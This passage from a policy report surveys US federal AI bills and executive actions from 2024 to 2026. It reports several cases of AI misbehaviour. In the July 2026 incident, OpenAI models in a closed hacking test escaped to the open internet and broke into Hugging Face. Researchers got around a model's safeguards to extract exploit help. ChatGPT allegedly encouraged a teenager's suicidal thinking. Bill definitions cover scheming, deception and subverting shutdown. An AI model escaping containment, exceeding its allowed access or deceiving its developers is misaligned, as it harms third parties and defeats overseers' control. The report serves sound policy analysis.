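The findings on hijacking and jailbreaks are useful to any company that might build on DeepSeek. But the public summary gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, and a 12-fold difference could mean 1 percent versus 12 percent or 5 percent versus 60 percent. Hijacking is also a danger regardless of who made the model or who the attacker is, since a criminal in Ohio could hijack a poorly protected American agent in the same way. The party-narrative test is the only one that measures the influence of a foreign state, and its results depend on the language used. In a later NIST test, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points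 when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English.

DeepSeek's rise explains part of the shift. The company released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, and any administration would probably have wanted it tested. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent over the following months, according to CAISI. But the center measured cost, adoption and party narratives because its new aims included assessing international competition, foreign influence and the spread of foreign AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also ordered evaluations of Chinese models, and the center has since evaluated other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4.

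### The bills that would have fixed the institute's purpose

A group of senators led by Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act in April 2024. It would have given NIST 90 days to establish a body called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute to help companies and agencies develop voluntary methods for assessing AI. The institute would have been required to assess systems, support red-teaming, publish tools to counter the poisoning of training data, write guidance on detecting and labeling AI-made content, and coordinate with allied institutes.

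The bill already named foreign adversaries among those who might exploit weaknesses in AI systems. It also barred organizations under the influence of certain governments, including China's, from using the institute's resources. NIST and the Energy Department would have run a testing program that gave priority to hacking by autonomous AI and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, using classified facilities if necessary. The departments could have added other capabilities, so the program could also have tested for loss of control.

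The act was less favorable to work on bias. Section 304, which the committee adopted at the urging of its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, would have prohibited federal policies holding that AI should be designed to prevent disparate impact. The act would have kept the word "safety" in the institute's name but ruled out part of the work Akin had listed for it.

Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu and the leaders of the House Science Committee introduced the House version, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, in September. Its title avoided the word "safety", and it proposed a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability to maintain American leadership in evaluating the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI. The bill would have allowed the center to conduct evaluations and research on measurement. It would have required the center to support research on risks "across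 several timescales", including demonstrable ones, and to assess how AI could create economic or national security risks. The bill did not mention foreign adversaries, discrimination or AI-made content.

Neither bill gave NIST new enforcement powers. The House bill also prohibited federal and state agencies from using information that a company shared with the center to regulate that company. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed the bill, and this prohibition helps explain why. It let developers show the center dangerous results without giving regulators evidence against them, but it also kept regulators from acting on those results. The House bill authorized $10 million for one year and expired after six years.

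Tsalidis and Klein (2024) compared the House and Senate bills in *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. They preferred the House bill's broader mission but the Senate bill's name, deadline and detailed testing standards. They expected both proposed bodies to struggle because both relied on voluntary cooperation. They also objected to a Senate amendment that would have kept China out of standards coalitions until it met its trade commitments, because technical talks with a rival might be the most valuable.

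The House committee approved its bill on September 11, 2024. The Senate committee formally reported its own on December 18, according to FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Both bills died when the Congress ended sixteen days later. The leaders' talks on attaching AI measures to must-pass legislation, the most likely route to passage, had already failed.

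Either bill would have limited Lutnick, though less than its supporters may have hoped. The Senate bill would have kept the institute's old name, its work on AI-made content and its cooperation with allies. The House bill would have protected little besides the five qualities and the duty to study risk over several timescales, because most activities were optional. Both would have allowed the evaluation of DeepSeek and let the executive branch keep deciding which models to test first. In June 2026 the House committee took up the subject again with a draft for a "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

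### Bills against Chinese AI and chips

DeepSeek's success alarmed members of Congress for several reasons. The company reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 had cost less than $6 million, which suggested that China could catch up cheaply. On January 27, 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek's app stored Americans' data in China. The company had also trained on Nvidia chips designed to comply with American export limits, so some members concluded that the limits were too weak or that smugglers were evading them.

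Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have prohibited imports of Chinese AI, exports of American AI to China, joint research, and American investment in Chinese AI companies. The bill treated almost any exchange with China as a threat, and its import ban was so broad that lawyers debated whether downloading DeepSeek's free model could be a crime. It would also have stopped American researchers from working with the developers of some Chinese models to find weaknesses in those models.

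Other members wrote narrower bills about the government's computers. In February Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed banning DeepSeek's app from federal devices. In June the leaders of the House committee on competition with China, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act with senators of both parties. Under the bill, a council that screens government suppliers would publish a list of AI developed by companies from adversary countries, and agencies could not use the listed AI except for purposes such as research and testing.

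These bills define the danger by a model's country of origin, while CAISI tries to measure it. The list would include Chinese models and leave out American ones regardless of how well they resist hijacking. Origin is a reasonable test for espionage, because a Chinese company may be unable to refuse its government's demands and evaluators may not find a well-hidden backdoor. It is a poor test for ordinary weaknesses, and it is hard to apply when an American company builds a product on downloaded Chinese weights.

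The chip bills tried to slow Chinese developers. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May with a House companion, would require advanced chips to include location verification and sellers to tell the Commerce Department if chips had been diverted, which supporters hoped would catch smugglers. Nvidia objected that built-in controls would give hackers and hostile states a new way to attack the chips, and Chinese regulators summoned the company in July over suspected backdoors. Verifying a chip's location does not require the power to shut it down, so Nvidia's objection applies more to a "kill switch" than to the bill.

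The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, got further. The Senate put it in its defense bill in October, but negotiators dropped it from the final act. Administration officials argued that selling chips to China kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Policymakers agreed that China was the threat but disagreed about whether selling it chips made the threat better or worse. Congress passed none of these bills in 2025, though the ban on DeepSeek in defense and intelligence systems became law through the defense act.

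### The exception: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The day before CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in which foreign adversaries are one of several dangers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing program to measure how likely an advanced model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers loss of control, weaponization by adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior", and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets, as well as attempts at any of these. The two senators' 2023 framework did not mention loss of control.

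The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes operating rules or safety limits without authorization;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
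- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Scheming, a separate category, means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities and objectives.

Only the last item on the list in the Senate bill's definition requires harm. A customer service chatbot that gives cooking advice when its operator has restricted it to refunds has deviated from its rules, so the definition covers ordinary malfunctions as well as a model that disables its own monitoring. California's law on frontier AI, signed the same day, generally counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The breadth does little harm in the Senate bill because the definition only determines what data the program collects and does not make companies liable for each deviation. Congress would need to narrow the definition before basing a license or a penalty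 on it.

Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to participate and, on request, provide code, training data, weights and technical details. They could not release a model unless they complied, and the minimum fine would be $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts these requirements with the voluntary commitments the government had relied on. However, models would not have to pass the tests, so a developer could still release one that schemed in every test after handing over the material.

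The bill applies earlier in a model's development than the Romney bill of 2024, which applied only when a company sought to release a model. Under this bill, a developer can be required to participate once it takes steps to start a training run. Changing the threshold would be slow, because the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition but Congress would have to enact a resolution approving it.

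The tests would mainly inform Congress. Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including options for licensing. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, among them "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill does not explain why it puts this program in the Energy Department, but its text suggests some reasons. It calls for classified testing and classified outside assessments, and for the government to hold model weights that a foreign state would want to steal. The department's nuclear laboratories have experience with such work, whereas CAISI's aims limit it to leading unclassified evaluations. The choice also had precedents. AGORA's summary of the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) describes an earlier bill that would have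 had the department evaluate AI risks, with $2.4 billion a year for its wider AI program. The Senate's 2024 institute bill relied on the same laboratories for its most sensitive tests.

Politics may also have mattered. FedScoop presented the bill as a counterpoint to Trump's retreat from the previous administration's focus on safety, and CAISI had just become industry's point of contact. The Secretary of Energy answers to the same President as the Secretary of Commerce, so moving the work from Commerce to Energy would not by itself protect it. The statutory list would offer more protection, because no secretary could remove loss of control from it. But the bill authorizes no money, and a secretary who thought the danger was not real could meet the deadlines with very little testing.

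## Accidents and harm to users: vehicles, weapons and chatbots, 2019 to 2026

The testing bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defined loss of control so loosely that the definition covered ordinary malfunctions, apparently unintentionally. No federal statute was written to cover ordinary AI malfunctions, which is odd because safety law in other industries usually starts with accidents.

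Congress regulates accidents in other fields product by product and assigns each product to an agency, which partly explains the gap. The Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, under the same law as other devices, and their makers must report deaths and serious injuries. A program that reads X-rays therefore has a regulator, while one that summarizes contracts has none. Members of Congress who worried about accidents have mostly written bills about one kind of product, and agencies have relied on powers that predate AI.

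### Three attempts at a self-driving car law

In 2017 the House unanimously passed the SELF DRIVE Act, and the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a companion bill, AV START. The House bill would have stopped states and cities from placing "unreasonable restrictions" on autonomous vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. Five Democratic senators led by Dianne Feinstein came out against the Senate version in March 2018, the same month an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. They objected that it would preempt state law and exempt manufacturers from existing vehicle standards without setting a deadline for new ones. Trial lawyers feared that companies would force injured passengers into private arbitration, and cyclists' and pedestrians' groups wanted protection for people outside the car.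 A redraft that December met some of these objections but did not win over the leading opponents, and the bill expired when that Congress ended. A 2021 version never left committee.

Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, introduced the third version in February 2026. *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) lists American leadership in the car industry first among its purposes and road safety second. A manufacturer would have to write a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk of death or injury, but would have to show it to the government only on request. In return, states could not ban a vehicle that had a safety case or require their own crash reports. A House Energy and Commerce panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 after its Democratic cosponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted no (Smart Cities Dive,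 2026).

Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced further. The House Transportation Committee oversees how trucks operate, while Energy and Commerce oversees the safety of car designs. In May 2026 the Transportation Committee put rules for driverless trucks into a $580 billion highway bill and approved it by 62 to 2. The title of *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) refers to this committee vote. Manufacturers would have to show that a truck drives at least as safely as a person, and a human operator would have to ride along with hazardous cargo or schoolchildren. The margin is weak evidence of support for these rules, since members were mainly voting for roads and bridges. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Democrat Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, said he would not start over, according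 to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026).

### The crash-reporting order of 2021

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, ordered car and technology companies to report crashes that involve automation, without waiting for Congress to act. It relied on the vehicle safety statute, first enacted in 1966, which lets it require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". Software that steers a car counts as motor vehicle equipment under that statute, so the agency did not need a definition of AI.

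NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a person remains responsible. A company must report a crash on a public road if either kind of system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it must still report a crash if its software handed control back to the driver just before the collision.

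| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Air bag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Lesser property damage | Monthly, with some exceptions | No report |

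The reporting period begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has checked the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. In 2026 the order named 106 companies, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimated that they would report about 5,400 crashes of automated driving systems and 3,700 of driver-assistance systems each year.

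The Trump administration kept the order in 2025 but relaxed it. It dropped a one-day reporting deadline for some crashes and stopped requiring monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. Commenters asked NHTSA to require reports of near misses too, but the agency refused because of the extra work for companies. The order runs for three years at a time, though the agency plans to turn it into a regulation.

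### What the reports have revealed

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), a study done for the agency, counted 1,493 separate crashes that companies reported between July 2021 and June 2025 with an automated driving system engaged. The agency now expects more than three times that number every year. The increase probably reflects larger fleets more than worse driving.

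The reports are most useful for prompting investigations. In May 2026 NHTSA began examining the driving software of Avride, an autonomous vehicle company, after reviewing video and the company's own reports of crashes in Texas. The cars had trouble changing lanes and responding to vehicles or objects in the lane ahead, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The order also gave the agency a way to punish companies that concealed information. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million, and Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

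The data are close to useless for comparing the safety of different cars, because companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drive. A firm with 100 crashes in 50 million miles would look worse than one with 20 in 2 million, although the second crashes five times as often per mile. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, found that Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. But Tesla's customers probably also drive the most miles with such systems on, and its cars automatically send crash data to the company, whereas another manufacturer may never learn that its software was on. Automatic reporting can also miss severe crashes. The Office of Senator Markey pointed out that a Tesla sends no data if the crash destroys its communications equipment.

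The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would fix part of this by requiring quarterly mileage reports for five years. But it would replace the order for automated driving systems, and companies would no longer have to report the minor crashes they now report monthly. The agency estimates that these make up nearly half of all reports on such systems. The deadline for reporting crashes would also lengthen from five days to at least ten.

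### Weapons that fail

Automated weapons caused fatal accidents long before the current AI boom. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen.

The main protection against such failures is general testing law. Since the 1980s Congress has barred the Defense Department from moving a major weapon into full production until it has undergone realistic operational tests, and an independent office reports the results to Congress. The rule applies whether or not the weapon contains AI. But it depends on the office's capacity, and in May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half. The rule also works poorly for software, because an update can change how a weapon behaves long after the tests.

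The rules for autonomous weapons come from a 2012 Defense Department directive, which the department revised in 2023. Designers must allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new systems that select and attack targets on their own. Congress has never enacted this standard, so a Secretary could weaken the directive without breaking a law. But Congress has required notice when the department changes the directive (the fiscal 2024 act), yearly reports on the weapons approved or deployed (fiscal 2025) and notice of waivers (fiscal 2026).

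Nuclear weapons are the one case in which members of Congress proposed an outright ban. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, with an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control". The bill never got a vote of its own. Congress addressed the same concern in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act, which became law in December 2024. The section makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

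The bill was stronger because it would have cut off funding, while the act says "should". The bill also covered the choice of targets, while the act's principle concerns the step after the President has decided. Neither directly addresses false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. An AI warning system that made the same mistake more persuasively could comply with both texts, because a human would still give the order.

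### Intimate images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, is the main federal law that protects individuals from harm done with AI. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or computer-made, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. Websites and apps that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They had a year to set up the removal process, and the FTC enforces the requirement.

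The Take It Down Act grew out of a 2023 case in which a classmate made fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and her family spent months trying to get them taken down. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wrote the bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It passed the Senate without objection and the House by 409 to 2. The law holds people responsible for publishing such pictures and platforms responsible for leaving them up, but it places no duty on the developers of image generators. Civil liberties groups warned that the 48-hour removal deadline, with no penalty for false requests, would lead platforms to delete lawful images too.

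Victims still had no federal right to sue the people who made the images. The DEFIANCE Act would give them one. The Senate passed it in January 2026, days after users of xAI's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with sexualized pictures of real women, but the House had not passed it by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

### Chatbots and minors

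Lawsuits drove the bills on chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Parents from both families testified to Hawley's Senate subcommittee that September, and in October Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots* reported that by July 2026 Florida had also sued OpenAI and Representative Valerie Foushee had cited recent tragedies when introducing another bill.

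| Bill | What providers would have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Verify ages, bar minors from AI companions, tell users they are talking to a machine | Introduced in both chambers |
| CHATBOT Act (Cruz) | Set up family accounts for under-13s, get parents' consent for teenagers, end targeted advertising to both | Introduced in the Senate |
| People-First Chatbot Act | Disable harmful design features for minors, assess safety monthly, stop training on minors' chats | Introduced in the House |
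| SAFE BOTs Act | Tell minors that the chatbot is an AI system and not a licensed professional | Passed the House on June 29, 2026, inside the KIDS Act |

The statuses are as of early August, except the Cruz bill's, which comes from the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. None of the four bills had become law.

The GUARD Act attributes the harm to a child's access to a simulated friend, Cruz's bill to parents' lack of control, and the People-First bill to the product's design. The measure that got furthest requires the least, and there is reason to doubt that it would have helped in the cases that inspired it. Character.AI already displayed a notice that its characters' statements were made up. A ban on companion chatbots might not have helped Raine either, since ChatGPT is a general assistant that he first used for schoolwork.

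### Why general accident bills failed

Some bills addressed AI accidents in general. A 2023 bill from Republican John Thune and Klobuchar would have required companies using AI in critical infrastructure, criminal justice and similar fields to assess its risks and certify that it met federal standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it died without a floor vote. The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people injured by a defective AI system sue its developer as they would the maker of any other defective product. Congress has not enacted it.

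Congress also did not enact earlier proposals for reporting AI incidents. In May 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed the Secure A.I. Act, which combined an AI security center at the National Security Agency with a public database of voluntary reports on safety and security incidents. Congress put a version of the center in the fiscal 2025 defense act but left out the database. In September 2024 Representatives Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would only have had NIST add AI flaws to its existing catalog of software vulnerabilities and consider a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The House Science Committee approved it within days, but it went no further. The frontier bills of 2026 would make reporting mandatory, though mainly for the few companies that build the largest models.

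The narrow bills had advantages that the general accident bills lacked. A senator could introduce Elliston Berry or Megan Garcia by name at a hearing, while a general accident bill protects people who have not yet been hurt. The narrow bills also dealt with one kind of product and gave the work to an agency that already did something similar. The Ross bill had an agency, but its supporters had no victims to present, and no industry saw itself as the subject. The bill would also have had to define an "AI incident". NHTSA never faced that problem, because a crash can be identified without knowing its cause.

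The self-driving car bills had a known victim, a single industry and an experienced agency, but they have stalled for nine years. They would require states to give up power over their own roads. By contrast, the TAKE IT DOWN Act added a federal crime and left state laws alone, and the nuclear policy wrote down what the government already said it did. The main child safety bills ran into the same dispute over preemption in December 2025. A sympathetic case seems to get a bill a hearing, but whether it passes depends more on what others would have to give up.

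Older laws also removed much of the urgency for new legislation. Once NHTSA could demand crash reports under a 1966 statute, members of Congress who cared mainly about safety had less reason to accept a compromise that overrode state rules. Existing law is weaker for chatbots. In September 2025 the FTC used its general powers to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children, but it has no standing rule that requires them to report a death.

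## Cyberattack and loss of control in federal bills, January to August 2026

The failed bills on AI accidents had no victim a senator could introduce at a hearing. In 2026, members of Congress had two concrete cases involving the most advanced AI models, and federal proposals changed after each. In the spring, models found software flaws that people had missed for decades. In July, OpenAI's models left a test and broke into another company.

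### The March framework

The White House began the year opposed to any new AI regulator. On March 20, it released the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Trump had ordered in December 2025. The framework asked Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create "any new federal rulemaking body" for AI. It also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully.

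Only one of the framework's recommendations deals with the dangers of frontier models. Under that recommendation, Congress would make sure that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand these models and plan for problems, partly by consulting the developers. The framework does not mention loss of control or discrimination.

Under these recommendations, states could not regulate AI development, and Congress would not create a new body to regulate it. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* infers that the administration would have preferred that nobody regulate it, but also stresses that the document is not binding. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* welcomed the recommendations, arguing that contradictory state laws were becoming too costly for American developers.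 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had proposed more regulation two days before the recommendations came out. Her draft would impose a duty of care on developers and override only those state laws that conflicted with it.

### Models that find software flaws

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos found nearly all the flaws without human guidance and wrote many of the programs that exploit them. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.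 By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called financial executives to an urgent meeting. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Industry and other White House officials resisted, and the administration dropped the idea.

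### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, with technology executives in attendance, but called it off that day. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). A leaked draft had given the government 90 days to examine a new model, which the version he signed on June 2 cut to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, with shortening the period and keeping the review voluntary when some officials wanted to require it.

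The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to strengthen the defenses of federal networks. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. It also asks the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who break into computers with AI. Its review of new models would work as follows:

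1. Agencies write classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold above which it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
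4. The developer and the government together choose the partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

Developers can decline to take part without penalty, and the order rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory license or permit. Officials had until August 1 to write the tests and design the framework.

Hacking ability alone decides whether a model is covered. The review would exclude a model that could help design a pathogen or that resisted shutdown, if it hacked poorly. Three days later, a presidential memorandum required the national security agencies' own AI to be "steerable, and controllable", but it set no such requirement for companies' other products. The review focuses on hacking partly because the recent evidence concerned hacking. Cybersecurity also suited an administration that wanted AI to spread quickly, because defenders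 can use the same models to find and repair flaws. The work fitted the NSA, which already has intrusion specialists, and prosecutors could use existing criminal statutes. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing move from AI safety toward security against outside threats.

CSIS doubted that the order would change what companies did, since the main developers already let CAISI test their models before release. The think tank GMF, in *A Tap on the Brakes* (2026), saw a small but meaningful shift, because the White House now accepted that government had a role in AI security. The order did add little to existing practice, but the White House had barely mentioned the subject three months earlier.

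That month the government also went beyond requests when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let it identify software flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later in June. The department had to rely on export law, which defines the threat as foreign access, even though anyone, including an American, could have used the weakness in Fable 5.

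### The June draft and its silence on bias

The same week as the order, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISI into law, which the two 2024 bills had failed to do, and authorized $100 million a year for it, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire auditors licensed by CAISI.

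Most of this framing came from the states. *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, says the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The dangers it lists for the auditors are cyberattack, biological and other weapons, and loss of control.

The draft also covered very different harms. It would have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, doubled the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud to $2 million, and ordered a study of whether federal officials press AI companies to limit what people can express. It contained nothing on discrimination, although Obernolte had co-chaired the 2024 House task force whose report had a chapter on civil rights. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, explains that bias had become "anathema" to Republicans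 working on AI regulation. House leaders had already removed civil rights language from the privacy bill in 2024 to win Republican votes.

Democrats could accept the omission more easily because the draft left general civil rights laws and state rules on the use of AI in place. But the omission mattered, because for three years the draft would have displaced state laws aimed specifically at AI development. A state could still have forbidden a landlord to use a discriminatory screening program, but it probably could not have required the program's developer to test for bias during training.

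### The July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in a closed environment with limited internet access. The models got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get help with the test. They included the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack, and the following week, on July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own.

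The incident was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack a real company. The tests planned under Executive Order 14409 would have measured the models' hacking skill, which OpenAI was already measuring, but not whether the models would stay inside the test.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their June draft, with several important changes, as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925.

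| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Federal overseer | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no sum authorized |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| State laws displaced | Those aimed at AI model development, for three years | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports for frontier AI, with no end date |
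| Employees who report violations | Protected from retaliation | No provision |
| Layoffs and fraud | Covered | Dropped |
| Discrimination | Not covered | Not covered |

The July incident is unlikely to have prompted all the stricter provisions. The introduced text has a drafting date of July 22, one day after OpenAI's disclosure, and the emergency powers alone take up about sixteen pages of deadlines, hearings and appeals. The sponsors had probably begun drafting these powers earlier, and the June export controls are a more plausible cause. One clause makes the new procedure the only way that any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could not use export law for that purpose again.

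### What counts as a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act takes its threshold for catastrophic risk from California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also keeps SB 53's three routes to such harm: (1) help with weapons, (2) cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and (3) escape from the control of its developer or user. But the federal bill adds "cyber" to the list of weapons. California's law covers a cyberattack when the model acts largely on its own. The federal definition would also cover a model that helps a human hacker write the attack, the danger Mythos had made clear in April. The bill also replaces California's "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available, so answering an amateur's question could count if the answer appears nowhere else.

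### Why loss of control needs no victim

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report any "critical safety incident", defined as unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model's deception of its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The list comes from state law, but in California, New York and Illinois, unauthorized access to weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. The federal bill drops that condition. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so California would require a report only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The federal bill would require one for the models' escape alone, provided they exceeded the compute threshold.

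The sponsors' summary does not explain the change, which would cover near misses that the state laws mostly leave out. Reporting is a small burden for a developer, so Congress would have less reason to require proof of danger for a report than for shutting a model down. The bill does require that proof before a shutdown.

The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control or require the Under Secretary to define it. A model that escapes from a test plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a coding agent does when it deletes a file it was told to keep. Developers would have to decide for themselves what to report, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill defined the term too broadly, covering almost any departure from instructions.

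### Three tiers and a licensed auditor

The bill's duties increase with a developer's size. Revenue and spending count over the preceding three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
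| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also retain a licensed independent verification organization |

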